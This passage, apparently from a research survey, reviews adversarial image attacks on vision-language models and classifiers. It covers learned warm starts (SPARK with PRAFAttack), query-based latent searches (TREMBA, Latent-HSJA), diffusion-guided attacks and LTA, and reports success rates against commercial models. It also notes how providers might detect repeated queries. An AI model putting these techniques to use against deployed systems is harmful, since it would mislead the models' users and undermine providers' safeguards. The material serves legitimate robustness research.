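MPCAttack, from *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), combines features from encoders trained in different ways. It uses a contrastive loss, which rewards similarity to the target and penalises similarity to other images. Its 300 steps take 56.1 TFLOPs.

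PRAFAttack (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*) is the strongest of the three in this comparison and takes about as much computation as MPCAttack. It matches the two images at intermediate layers of the encoders as well as at the last one. To choose the layers, it computes the gradient of each layer's matching loss on the unaltered photograph, ranks the layers by how closely these gradients agree with the final layer's gradient, and takes those ranked first, third and fifth. Skipping ranks avoids choosing near-duplicates. Within a chosen layer, the attack compares only the 60% of image patches that already match best, because the two pictures have different layouts and many patches have no sensible counterpart.

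PRAFAttack also begins with a coarse target. The first stage shrinks the target to 56 by 56 pixels and then enlarges it, the next uses 112 by 112, and the last uses the full 224 by 224. In a test on 100 pairs, dropping the layer selection lowered average success from 81.4% to 62.8%. Dropping either the coarse-to-fine targets or the patch filter lowered it by only four or five points.

### How the generator builds a perturbation

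SPARK starts from uniform random noise, as a gradient attack might, and improves it in a loop. The surrogate encoders first turn the target picture into a vector $z_t$. The network $G_\theta$ then receives the source photograph, this vector, the current perturbation and the number of the pass, and outputs a correction:

$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + G_\theta\big(x_s,\, z_t,\, \tanh(h^{(k)}),\, k\big), \qquad \delta^{(k+1)} = \epsilon \tanh\big(h^{(k+1)}\big).$$

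The corrections add up in $h$, which can take any value. Because the hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation $\delta$ stays within the budget without clipping. With a budget of 16 levels, an $h$ of 1 changes a pixel value by about 12 levels, and an $h$ of 2 changes it by about 15.

The same network runs on every pass, four times by default. It is a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes the image at several resolutions, with a Transformer in the middle to exchange information between distant parts of the image. The network is small, with 9.8 million parameters.

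Shahgir and colleagues trained it on 50,400 image pairs from 800 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They paired each source class with one fixed target class and drew 63 image pairs for each such pairing. After every pass, the training procedure takes a random crop of the perturbed photograph and computes the PRAFAttack loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -S_{\text{global}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{CLS}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{patch}}.$$

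$S_{\text{global}}$ is the similarity of the final encodings. At the chosen intermediate layers, $L_{\text{CLS}}$ measures the mismatch in each layer's summary vector and $L_{\text{patch}}$ measures the mismatch in its patches. The average loss over the four passes updates the generator, while the three surrogate encoders stay frozen. CLIP ViT-B/16 and OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 were trained on captioned images, and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 was trained on images alone. Training the generator used 8.2 million samples, so each pair came up about 160 times.

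SPARK is trained to produce finished attacks, with nothing in the training to make them good starting points for further optimisation. The gradient attack that follows keeps its own loss and update rule.

The loop matters more than the size of the network. A wider network that ran once, using about as much computation as four passes of SPARK, had a 43.7% success rate on familiar classes, compared with SPARK's 53.4%. Giving each of the four passes its own weights quadrupled the parameters to 39.1 million but lowered the success rate to 50.8%. This larger model had lower losses than SPARK on both the training and validation images, so it had not overfitted to the photographs. Shahgir and colleagues suggest it overfitted to the surrogate encoders, which are the same in training and validation. Only tests on other models can reveal this kind of overfitting, so a generator's validation loss is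 a poor guide to its transferability.

The choice of loss had an even larger effect than sharing the weights. When MPCAttack's contrastive loss replaced PRAFAttack's loss, the same generator reached only 41.6%.

### Strength and cost on the same pairs

The judge, the language model Qwen3.8-27B, rated the similarity of the victim's captions for the altered photograph and the target picture from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The results below are averages over six open VLMs with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, on 1,000 new pairs from the familiar classes and with a budget of 16 levels. The computation figures for the 50-step and 600-step runs and for the hybrids are calculated from the computation per step.

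| Attack | Gradient steps | TFLOPs per image | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK, four passes | 0 | 0.373 | 53.4% |
| SPARK, then PRAFAttack | 50 | 9.9 | 63.4% |
| PRAFAttack | 300 | 57.0 | 61.6% |
| SPARK, then PRAFAttack | 300 | 57.4 | 69.0% |
| PRAFAttack | 600 | 114.0 | 66.8% |
| SPARK, then PRAFAttack | 600 | 114.4 | 70.2% |

The four generator passes take about as much computation as two gradient steps. With them, PRAFAttack gains 7.4 points at 300 steps, or matches its usual result with a sixth of the steps. These figures don't include the computation used to train the generator.

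Gradient steps also raise success further than extra generator passes do. Using six passes instead of four, with a generator trained for six, raised SPARK's own success from 53.4% to 54.9%. Running the four-pass generator for up to 24 passes gained at most about one point, while fifty steps of PRAFAttack gained ten. The generator seems to stop producing useful corrections at around 55%, after which further progress requires gradients computed on the particular image.

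It is less clear whether the warm start gives a better final result or only a quicker one. Doubling the steps from 300 to 600 adds 5.2 points to PRAFAttack from a random start but only 1.2 points from SPARK, so SPARK's lead shrinks from 7.4 points to 3.4. Shahgir and colleagues report that PRAFAttack from a random start keeps improving beyond 1,000 steps, but they did not run the comparison that far, so the lead might eventually disappear.

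Starting from SPARK's output still saves about half the optimisation steps. Across all three test sets, which add unseen classes and a different photo collection, SPARK followed by 300 steps averages 62.5%, slightly more than the 61.0% that PRAFAttack reaches after 600 steps from a random start. At 600 steps, the hybrid remains ahead on all six victim models, although its lead on InternVL3.5 and Phi-4 is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

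The other two attacks gained more from SPARK. At 300 steps, MPCAttack rose from 48.5% to 59.9% and M-Attack-V2 from 50.5% to 65.8%. As Shahgir and colleagues argue, this shows that the warm start is useful beyond the loss it was trained with, but the benefit of a warm start in itself is probably smaller than these gains. SPARK learned from PRAFAttack's loss, which is better than the other two on these encoders, so it also gives MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2 some of the benefit of a stronger objective. A short run of PRAFAttack before either of them might have produced similar gains, but nobody has reported that test. The 7.4-point gain for PRAFAttack itself is a cleaner measure, because the generator and the gradient steps then optimise nearly the same objective.

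SPARK's advantage over earlier generators is harder to judge. AnyAttack, a generator pretrained at large scale for attacks on VLMs, scored 0.4% on the familiar classes. Shahgir and colleagues caution that the two generators take different inputs, because AnyAttack does not receive the source photograph. It therefore cannot tailor the perturbation for a target to the photograph it will be added to.

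Published success rates for AnyAttack also differ by far more than chance can explain. Wang, Ma and colleagues measured between 0.3% and 3.0% on six open VLMs and between 0.4% and 1.0% on six commercial ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured between 19% and 31% on three commercial models, with the same budget of 16 levels. They used only 100 image pairs, but sampling error alone could not turn a true rate of 1% into 28%. The victim models, target pictures and judges differed, and the versions of AnyAttack may have differed too. Until someone explains the discrepancy, 0.4% is not a reliable baseline for generators.

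### New classes, new photographs and new encoders

A trained generator may rely on having seen similar images. To test this, Shahgir and colleagues kept 200 ImageNet classes out of SPARK's training. They also used ObjectNet, a separate collection of images of everyday objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, after removing the classes SPARK had trained on. PRAFAttack runs for 300 steps in each case.

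| Attack | Familiar classes | Unseen classes | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK alone | 53.4% | 40.8% | 19.9% |
| PRAFAttack alone | 61.6% | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| SPARK, then PRAFAttack | 69.0% | 66.6% | 52.0% |
| Gain over PRAFAttack alone | 7.4 points | 7.8 points | 9.0 points |

Every attack succeeds less often on ObjectNet than on the familiar classes, but SPARK alone loses almost two-thirds of its success, while PRAFAttack loses less than a third. SPARK remains at least as useful as a starting point, though. On ObjectNet it fails on four out of five pairs by itself but still raises PRAFAttack's success by nine points, so a starting perturbation evidently does not have to fool the victim model to be useful.

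The strongest argument for the hybrid over the generator alone is that the gradient steps largely remove the generator's weakness on new material, because they work on the actual photograph and target.

The fixed class pairings may somewhat inflate SPARK's results on classes seen in training. Each source class always has the same target class, so the network could partly memorise how to alter, for example, a photograph of a teapot so that it is classified as a beagle. The test with unseen classes changes both the classes and the pairings. Pairing familiar classes in new ways would separate the effect of new pairings from that of new classes, but Shahgir and colleagues do not report such a test.

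The SPARK paper does test a change of surrogates, with PRAFAttack's strongest version. This version uses five encoders, only two of which SPARK trained on, and takes 893 TFLOPs for 300 steps, about 16 times as much as the three-encoder version. Without retraining, SPARK raised the attack's average success on the six open VLMs from 72.6% to 76.2% on familiar classes and from 53.6% to 59.6% on ObjectNet. The gain on familiar classes is half that with three encoders, which is unsurprising because the attack starts from a higher success rate and the generator was trained on a smaller share of the surrogates.

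The five-encoder attack also transferred to three commercial models. Each cell gives PRAFAttack's success rate from a random start and then from SPARK:

| Images | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar classes | 31.9% → 36.8% | 69.1% → 72.1% | 45.5% → 50.7% |
| Unseen classes | 30.4% → 37.6% | 64.7% → 70.0% | 41.6% → 47.0% |
| ObjectNet | 16.4% → 17.3% | 45.9% → 49.6% | 28.3% → 36.1% |

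SPARK helps in all nine cases, by between 0.9 and 7.8 points. When the three image sets are combined, the gain is statistically significant for each model. But the choice of victim model matters far more than the starting point. Claude Opus 5.5 follows the target about twice as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, with or without SPARK.

The absolute percentages also depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-6.1 Terra rated the same captions from the open VLMs, its scores were 0.116 higher on average. PRAFAttack's success rate on familiar classes rose from 72.6% to 82.4%, a larger change than SPARK's contribution, which fell from 3.7 points to 2.9. Success rates are therefore hard to compare between papers, but comparisons within one paper are reasonably reliable because the same judge scores both attacks.

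### A smaller perturbation budget

Halving the budget to 8/255 weakens every attack. PRAFAttack's success rate on familiar classes drops from 61.6% to 22.5%, and a new SPARK generator trained for the smaller budget reaches 22.1%. Combining the two reaches 25.4%. This is a gain of 2.9 points over PRAFAttack alone, compared with 7.4 at the larger budget, but both gains are about an eighth of PRAFAttack's own success rate. At 600 steps, the gain falls to 1.7 points.

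The generator trained for 16 levels works poorly at 8. Halving its finished perturbations gave a success rate of 2.6%, and clipping them to the new limit gave 3.8%. Clipping after every pass, so that the network could respond to the smaller perturbation, still gave only 5.3%. The best pattern at 8 levels appears to differ from the one at 16 in more than strength, so the network has to learn it from scratch. However, Shahgir and colleagues tested the shrunken perturbations only as finished attacks. Such perturbations might still be decent starting points, since SPARK's output can help as a starting point on ObjectNet, where it mostly fails on its own.

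### What the warm start supplies

The attack can still reach a solution from a random start. PRAFAttack has a step size of one level, so a pixel can cross the whole range from −16 to +16 in 32 steps, and the attack runs for 300. If the start still matters after that, it presumably affects which of many possible solutions the optimisation reaches. It is less clear what useful information SPARK's starting point contains that random noise lacks. That information could be specific to the photograph and target, or it could help with almost any image.

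In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) found the second kind of help in a related system. PrivMark protects privacy by altering a photograph so that VLMs are less likely to mention a person's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight, and more likely to refuse direct questions about them. It first computes a steering vector, which is the average difference between a VLM's internal activations for answers that reveal such details and for answers that do not. It then optimises the pixels for 100 steps, with a fairly large budget of 26/255, so that the photograph itself pushes the activations in the direction of this vector.

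The optimisation starts from the output of a small generator. Replacing this output with zeros, with the same amount of computation, lowered the suppression and refusal rates by 4 to 8 points. This resembles SPARK, but Xing and colleagues found that the generator's outputs for different photographs were nearly identical. Their average pairwise cosine similarity was 0.952, and 93.6% of their total energy (the sum of their squared pixel changes) lay along one shared direction.

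The generator had in effect learned a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images. In terms of the training objective for generators, it is what remains when the output may not depend on the image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, J\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Once someone has computed such a pattern, using it as a starting point takes no network and no computation beyond an addition.

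The design of PrivMark's generator partly builds this result in. Its output is

$$\delta_0 = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\alpha\, u + G_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $u$ is a universal perturbation computed beforehand and $\alpha$ is a learned weight. The network $G_\theta$ only has to add what is specific to the photograph, and it adds very little. The 93.6% therefore shows that this generator found little reason to depart from a universal pattern that it already had. It does not show that any generator would arrive at one.

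Xing and colleagues expect the universal pattern alone to recover most of the gain, and they recommend it as the default. They have not yet compared it with the full generator using the same amount of computation. Their guess is plausible, but 6% of the energy could still matter if it is the part that points each optimisation in the right direction.

SPARK receives a new target for each pair, whereas PrivMark pushes every photograph towards the same two behaviours. One fixed pattern can therefore work for every photograph in PrivMark, but it cannot make one photograph look like a teapot and the next like a beagle, as SPARK's task requires. SPARK succeeds on 53.4% of pairs with hundreds of different target classes, so its outputs must vary with the target, and a single universal perturbation cannot fully explain its success.

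These perturbations could still have a large part in common. A perturbation that turns one object into another has to hide the original content from the encoders and introduce the new content, and the hiding might work in much the same way on most photographs. A shared component would explain why SPARK helps on ObjectNet even though it rarely succeeds there alone. Partial information about the target would explain it equally well, since a perturbation can move the encoding considerably closer to the target without changing the caption.

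A few simple controls could distinguish between these explanations. One could start PRAFAttack from the average of many SPARK outputs, which would keep only what they share. If that did nearly as well as SPARK's output for the actual photograph and target, a stored pattern could replace the generator. One could also start from an output that SPARK made for the same target but a different photograph, or for the same photograph but a different target. Shahgir and colleagues report none of these tests in their main results or appendix, and they do not measure how similar SPARK's outputs are to one another. Their ablations show which design makes the best standalone generator, but not which gives PRAFAttack the best starting point.

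A third possibility is that SPARK mainly lets the attack skip its noisy early steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues showed that successive gradients agree poorly, and a generator trained on millions of random crops has averaged out much of that noise. If so, M-Attack-V2 should benefit least from SPARK, because it already averages ten crops at each step, but it gained the most. The stronger loss used to train SPARK may account for that, so the result is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

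### Learned starts in other settings

Generators were used to learn starting perturbations before SPARK. Shahgir and colleagues cite 2022 work by Jia and co-workers, who trained a generator to start attacks on image classifiers. They used it to speed up adversarial training, in which developers harden a classifier by training it on adversarial examples made against it. This requires a new attack on every training image, so saving even a few steps per attack is valuable. Jia's generator needs gradients from the victim model, which are available to a developer who owns the model but not in a transfer attack, whereas SPARK needs no access to the victim.

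An informed start does not require a generative model at all. BMAT, introduced by Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, learns a starting perturbation for the image at hand by optimisation alone. It treats the start as a variable in its own right and asks which start would lead a short attack to the most transferable result. This is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another:

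$$\min_{s}\; -L_P\big(\phi_K(s)\big), \qquad \phi_0 = s.$$

Here $s$ is the starting point, $\phi_K(s)$ is the perturbation after $K$ attack steps from $s$, and $L_P$ is the loss on a model $P$ that stands in for the unknown victim.

Each step of the inner attack changes the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss and, in the same backward pass, changes the surrogate's weights to lower it. The perturbation therefore cannot rely on quirks that are easily corrected by changing the weights. The outer level then requires the gradient of the final perturbation with respect to the starting point. Storing and differentiating through all the inner steps would take a lot of memory, so Liu and colleagues approximate this gradient by solving a system of linear equations. After two or three such rounds, BMAT restores the surrogate's original weights and runs an ordinary ten-step attack from the learned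 start.

Liu and colleagues tested BMAT on untargeted attacks transferred from a ResNet-50 to ten other classifiers. PGD averaged 13.4% with 10 steps and 13.7% with 40, so extra steps from an ordinary start barely helped. BMAT reached 18.6% with 30 inner steps and 10 final ones. But in this comparison BMAT used a second network, Inception-v3, as the stand-in $P$, while PGD had only the ResNet-50.

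A version that builds $P$ from the ResNet-50 itself, by randomly varying its weights, avoids this advantage and averages 18.9% success. Nearly half of its total improvement comes from MobileNet, where success rose from 36.6% to 63.2%. The average over the other nine victims rose only from 10.8% to 14.0%.

BMAT learns a separate starting point for each image, which avoids the need for a training set and a separate training phase but adds computation to every attack. Added to a standard attack that combines momentum with random resizing, its fast version raised the average success rate from 39.5% to 46.5%, but it also increased the time per image from 0.35 to 1.49 seconds and tripled memory use. Once trained, SPARK produces a starting point with about as much computation as two gradient steps. For a few hundred images and a new set of surrogates, BMAT could well take less computation overall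 than training a generator. Nobody has yet compared a BMAT start with a generated one on the same task.

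## TREMBA, a search through a generator's latent space with queries

TREMBA uses its generator throughout the attack, whereas SPARK uses its generator only before the gradient steps, which then change the pixels freely. In *Black-box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, Huang and Zhang (2019) trained an encoder and a decoder to fool a few surrogate models, then attacked an unknown victim model by searching over the decoder's input. TREMBA is a score-based attack because the search relies on the victim's class scores for each candidate image and needs no surrogate gradients. Against a ResNet-34, a targeted TREMBA attack took about 1,200 queries per image, compared with about 14,400 for a similar search over pixels.

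### The two stages

The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns a photograph $x$ into a small latent code $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the code into a perturbation:

$$\delta(z) = \epsilon \tanh(\mathcal{D}(z)).$$

As in SPARK, the hyperbolic tangent keeps the change to every pixel within the budget. The decoder outputs only the perturbation, so the photograph loses no detail to compression.

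In the first stage, the encoder and decoder train together against the surrogates. For a target class $t$, the loss is

$$L(F, x+\delta) = \max\Big(\max_{j\neq t} F(x+\delta)_j - F(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $F(\cdot)_j$ is the raw score for class $j$. The loss falls as the target's score pulls ahead of every other score, until the lead reaches $\kappa$. Huang and Zhang set $\kappa$ to 200, a very large lead, because larger margins transfer better.

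The second stage attacks the victim $F_v$, starting from $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. The victim's gradient is unavailable, so TREMBA estimates it with natural evolution strategies (NES). At each step, NES draws $b$ random directions $u_k$ from a standard Gaussian, moves the code a little way along each, and queries the victim with the resulting images:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{b\,\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{b} L\big(F_v,\, x+\delta(z+\sigma u_k)\big)\,u_k, \qquad z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,\hat g.$$

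Directions that raise the loss get more weight in the sum, and the update moves the code away from them. On average, $\hat g$ equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the loss. Huang and Zhang used $b = 20$, so each step takes 20 queries.

### Why a small latent space saves queries

The encoder halves the image's height and width four times and outputs eight channels. It therefore turns a 224 × 224 colour image, which consists of 150,528 numbers, into a code of 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 numbers.

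Twenty random directions cover very little of a large space. If the loss is roughly linear near the current point, the cosine similarity between the true gradient in $n$ dimensions and an estimate from $b$ queries is at best about $\sqrt{b/(n+b)}$. With 20 queries, this limit is 0.01 over pixels and 0.11 over TREMBA's codes. A pixel search would need about 1,900 queries per step to estimate the direction as accurately.

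A small latent space is useful only if it contains strong perturbations. AutoZOOM, an earlier attack, also searches the latent space of an autoencoder, but one trained only to reconstruct its input. In Huang and Zhang's targeted tests, AutoZOOM succeeded on 26% to 32% of images, while plain NES over pixels succeeded on at least 94%. Shrinking AutoZOOM's latent code to 512 numbers lowered its untargeted success rate from about 95% to between 64% and 72%. So most of TREMBA's advantage seems to come from training the decoder against surrogates, and the small code then lets the attack search that decoder's latent space with few queries.

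### The 2019 results

Huang and Zhang split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49,000 for training the generator and 1,000 for testing. The surrogates were VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. The perturbation budget was about 8 levels, and the attack could make up to 50,000 queries per image. The results are for convolutional networks that are now old and had no defences. The table shows the success rate and average number of queries when the target class was the tench, a fish.

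| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES over pixels | 94.9%, 12,283 | 93.9%, 14,418 | 95.7%, 12,538 | 97.8%, 10,276 |
| NES from a transferred start | 96.3%, 6,854 | 96.0%, 8,737 | 96.6%, 8,627 | 98.0%, 9,375 |
| Trans-P-RGF | 98.1%, 2,262 | 93.6%, 6,309 | 94.7%, 7,263 | 91.6%, 10,048 |
| TREMBA | 98.5%, 853 | 96.4%, 1,206 | 98.5%, 1,124 | 99.2%, 1,210 |

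The transferred start is a perturbation computed with PGD on the same surrogates. Trans-P-RGF also starts from such a perturbation, and it uses the surrogates' gradients to choose which directions to try. The average query counts include a penalty for failing on images where the best attack succeeds, and this penalty makes up over a third of Trans-P-RGF's average on MobileNetV2. TREMBA's lead is much too large for the penalty to explain.

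Warm-starting a search over pixels saves between 9% and 44% of the queries, and TREMBA saves around 90%. However, TREMBA also starts from a different point, because its encoder supplies the first latent code. Running the pixel search from the generator's first output would show how much of the saving comes from searching the latent space, but Huang and Zhang do not report this experiment.

The search hardly matters for untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of about 13 levels, the easiest setting. TREMBA averaged 8 queries there on VGG-19 and MobileNetV2. A single NES step takes 20 queries, so the generator's first output must already have fooled the victim on well over half of the images. Targeted attacks with the same budget did need the search, and took between 224 and 443 queries.

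*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) compares 20 black-box attacks using results from the original papers. For untargeted attacks with the 13-level budget, it lists 27 queries for TREMBA on ResNet-34 and 73 for Square Attack on ResNet-50, both with success rates of essentially 100%. The comparison is rough at best because the victim models differ. Mahmood and Rathbun also warn that success rates are comparable only when the papers impose the same limits on queries and perturbation size. Square Attack changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It needs no surrogate and no training, whereas each TREMBA generator trains for 500 passes over its images, and a targeted attack needs a separate generator for each class.

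### How far queries can correct for a poor surrogate

A pure transfer attack gets no feedback on whether its image worked. TREMBA uses the victim's scores to guide every step, so it can abandon a direction that fooled the surrogates but has no effect on the victim. Mahmood and Rathbun found that the best query-based attacks succeeded more often than the transfer attacks in their survey.

Each query takes time, and commercial services charge for it. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) gives a price of $0.001 per query at Clarifai, an image-recognition company. At that rate, the ResNet-34 attacks above would cost about $1.20 per image with TREMBA and $14.40 with NES over pixels. A provider can also notice hundreds of nearly identical photographs from one account, or disturb the search by adding noise to the model's inputs or outputs.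 Many services return only a label or a few top scores, which is too little for TREMBA as described.

The correction is also limited because the search can use the victim's scores only to choose among perturbations that the decoder can produce. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) retested TREMBA with a budget of 4 levels. It succeeded on 89.6% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 3.6% against an adversarially trained one. Square Attack, which is not confined to a decoder's outputs, reached 16.1% on the adversarially trained network. On four of the most robust networks available, TREMBA succeeded on between 1.1% and 1.5% of images and Square Attack on between 8.6% and 8.9%.

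Doubling the number of queries raised TREMBA's success on the adversarially trained network only from 32.7% to 37.8%, in a setting where it almost always fooled the ordinary one. The choice of surrogates mattered more. When Djilani and colleagues trained TREMBA on robust surrogates, its success against the ordinary ResNet-50 dropped from 89.6% to 67.5%. Against robust victims, using robust surrogates raised success by about six points on average across the attacks they tested.

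Huang and Zhang had already obtained better results against a defended victim by training on a similarly defended surrogate. With a budget of 8 levels, TREMBA fooled an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 on 49.6% of images, compared with 29.7% for NES over pixels. The attack evidently still depends on the surrogate, although queries reduce that dependence.

A small search space can also be built without a generator. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) proposes BASES, which runs a gradient attack on several surrogates and uses the victim's replies to adjust each surrogate's weight. The search has one dimension per surrogate, and a new target class needs no training. The BASES paper argues that this space is better than TREMBA's. In the retest by Djilani and colleagues, however, TREMBA did better, at least for untargeted attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50, where it reached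 89.6% with four surrogates and BASES reached 81.1% with ten.

### Searching with labels alone

Na and colleagues adapted the idea to victims that return only the top label. Their attack, Latent-HSJA, searches the latent space of StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network trained to produce realistic faces. A face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million numbers, while its latent code has 9,216. The attack starts from the code $w_t$ of a face that the victim already assigns to the target class. It then moves towards the code $w_s$ of the source photograph for as long as the label allows:

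$$\min_w \|w - w_s\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(G(w)) = t.$$

Every intermediate image has the target label, so the success rate is always 100%, and the useful measure is how close the result gets to the source image. Na and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, a perceptual distance for which lower is closer, on a classifier of 307 identities. After 500 queries, Latent-HSJA reached 0.164, compared with 0.313 for the same search over pixels. After 20,000 queries, the pixel search was closer, at 0.029 compared with 0.049 for Latent-HSJA. The latent search quickly gets the coarse features right and then stalls, so Na and colleagues suggest starting with it and finishing over pixels.

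Even the early lead is somewhat flattering. For Latent-HSJA, they measured the distance to StyleGAN2's reconstruction of the source, which leaves out the error in the reconstruction itself. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, remove most of that error by adding only the decoded difference to the original photograph:

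$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + G(z) - G(\mathcal{E}(x)).$$

They also argue that this doubles the dimension of the search space, from $k$ to up to $2k$. However, their theorem covers differences between any two decoded images. For a given photograph, $G(\mathcal{E}(x))$ is fixed, so the possible results are the decoder's outputs shifted by a constant and still have at most $k$ dimensions. An attack on one image benefits from the better reconstruction but has no extra directions to search.

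### Queries inside a diffusion model

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies score-based search to Stable Diffusion. The attack inverts a photograph over the last five of 20 denoising steps and then denoises it again. It adjusts the latent six times, once before the first of these five steps and once after each, using up to $Q$ queries each time. With $Q = 120$, an image takes at most 720 queries.

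They tried six search methods. The strongest, ZOsignSGD, is close to NES. Let $S(x)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the victim gives to the most likely wrong class for the decoded image. The method estimates

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q\,\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[S(x_t+\sigma u_k)-S(x_t)\big]\,u_k$$

and moves every latent coordinate by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign of $\hat g$, within a limit.

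The victim's answers can also change the text condition that guides the denoising. Normally the model compares its noise prediction for the original class name, $c$, with its prediction for no prompt, $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference. Adaptive-target guidance adds a pull towards the victim's current runner-up class, $c'$:

$$\tilde\eta = \eta_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + w\big[\eta_\theta(x_t,c)-\eta_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big] + s\big[\eta_\theta(x_t,c')-\eta_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

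Finding the runner-up takes one query per step. Target-search guidance looks for a small change to the original prompt's encoding that raises $S$. This search takes up to 61 queries per step but alters the picture less.

The results below are averages over eleven ImageNet classifiers. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and a lower FID means the images as a group look more like real photographs. APA-GC was the strongest transfer attack in the comparison.

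| Attack | Maximum queries | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| ZOsignSGD on latents | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| with target-search guidance | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| ZOsignSGD on latents | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| with adaptive-target guidance, $s=2.5$ | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

For ZOsignSGD, using extra queries on the latents works better than using them on the prompt. The runner-up guidance, which draws on the diffusion model's knowledge of classes, needs almost no queries but noticeably lowers image quality. It is also very weak by itself, leaving a ResNet-50 at 85.2% accuracy, compared with 20.8% for the latent search alone and 14.2% for the two together (at $Q = 60$ and $s = 1.5$).

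Denoising can also hinder the search. In a two-dimensional toy example, an unguided query attack fooled the victim in only 10% of runs, compared with 29% for a transfer attack, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. Adaptive-target guidance raised the query attack's success rate to 100%.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues argue that transfer attacks depend on how well the surrogate and the victim agree. A surrogate's gradient pushes the image across the surrogate's decision boundary, but the image may still be on the original side of the victim's. Queries locate the victim's own boundary. The argument is sound in principle, and the retest of TREMBA shows how much a mismatch can weaken an attack. Their own numbers are less direct evidence, because they average each transfer attack's results over many single surrogates, which hides the effect of a good or bad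 match. An attacker could choose the best surrogate or combine several. APA-GC also reduced four adversarially trained networks to about a fifth of their original accuracy, the same share as for ordinary networks, although all four came from early and fairly weak forms of adversarial training.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the diffusion model contributes to query efficiency. The six search methods come from *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 59 black-box attacks, where they work on pixels. Chen, Cheng and colleagues do not report how those pixel versions perform with 720 queries. They do compare their attack with a version of Latent-HSJA adapted to the same diffusion model, which left a ResNet-50 at 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. The adapted attack did worse with more queries because its images end up so close to the decision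 boundary that rounding to whole pixel values often restores the correct label. But Latent-HSJA uses only labels, so it has much less information to work with than their attack.

The new figures also cannot be compared with TREMBA's, because the diffusion attack does not limit how much each pixel value can change. Its images at 720 queries have an average signal-to-noise ratio of 23.3 decibels relative to the originals, which corresponds to a typical change of about 17 levels per pixel value. TREMBA's main tests allowed no pixel value to change by more than 8 levels.

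## LTA, gradient ascent in the latent space of an autoencoder

The Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), which Shaar and colleagues introduced in March 2026, uses the decoder from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. This decoder was trained only to reconstruct ordinary images, whereas TREMBA's was trained to produce perturbations before the search began. LTA sends no queries to the victim and instead follows a surrogate's gradient back through the decoder to the latent code. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averaged 89.9% success on a set of undefended classifiers, compared with 83.4% for the best pixel attack in the same test. Some of that lead probably comes from LTA being allowed to exceed the perturbation budget that the pixel attacks had to meet.

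### How the attack works

LTA encodes the photograph $x$ as $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$, a code with 48 times fewer numbers than the image has pixel values. It then adjusts the code for 150 steps and decodes the result. In outline, the objective is

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[J\big(f(T(\mathcal{D}(z))),\, y\big)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, R_\epsilon\big(\mathcal{D}(z) - x\big).$$

The first term is the surrogate's loss on the decoded image, averaged over random transformations $T$, a technique called expectation over transformations (EOT). At each step LTA draws four transformations, which resize the image by a random factor, vary the interpolation method and crop the result. EOT is useful here because the decoder's output may differ in size from a victim model's input, and each victim resizes and crops images in its own way.

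The second term, $R_\epsilon$, penalises pixel changes beyond the budget $\epsilon$, with weight $\lambda$. Unlike the projection in the ordinary pixel loop, this penalty does not strictly enforce the budget, so the attack can exceed it wherever doing so raises the loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

LTA also applies a Gaussian blur in latent space at regular intervals, to remove artefacts that build up during the optimisation.

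*Latent Magic* (2023) had already used this kind of autoencoder in an attack, perturbing the latent codes of the one in Stable Diffusion.

### Transfer to undefended models

The two strongest pixel attacks in most of the tests, BFA and P2FA, target a surrogate's internal features instead of its final output. BFA, introduced in *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses the intermediate images of an ordinary attack to identify features that only the surrogate relies on, then gives them less weight than features that other networks are likely to share.

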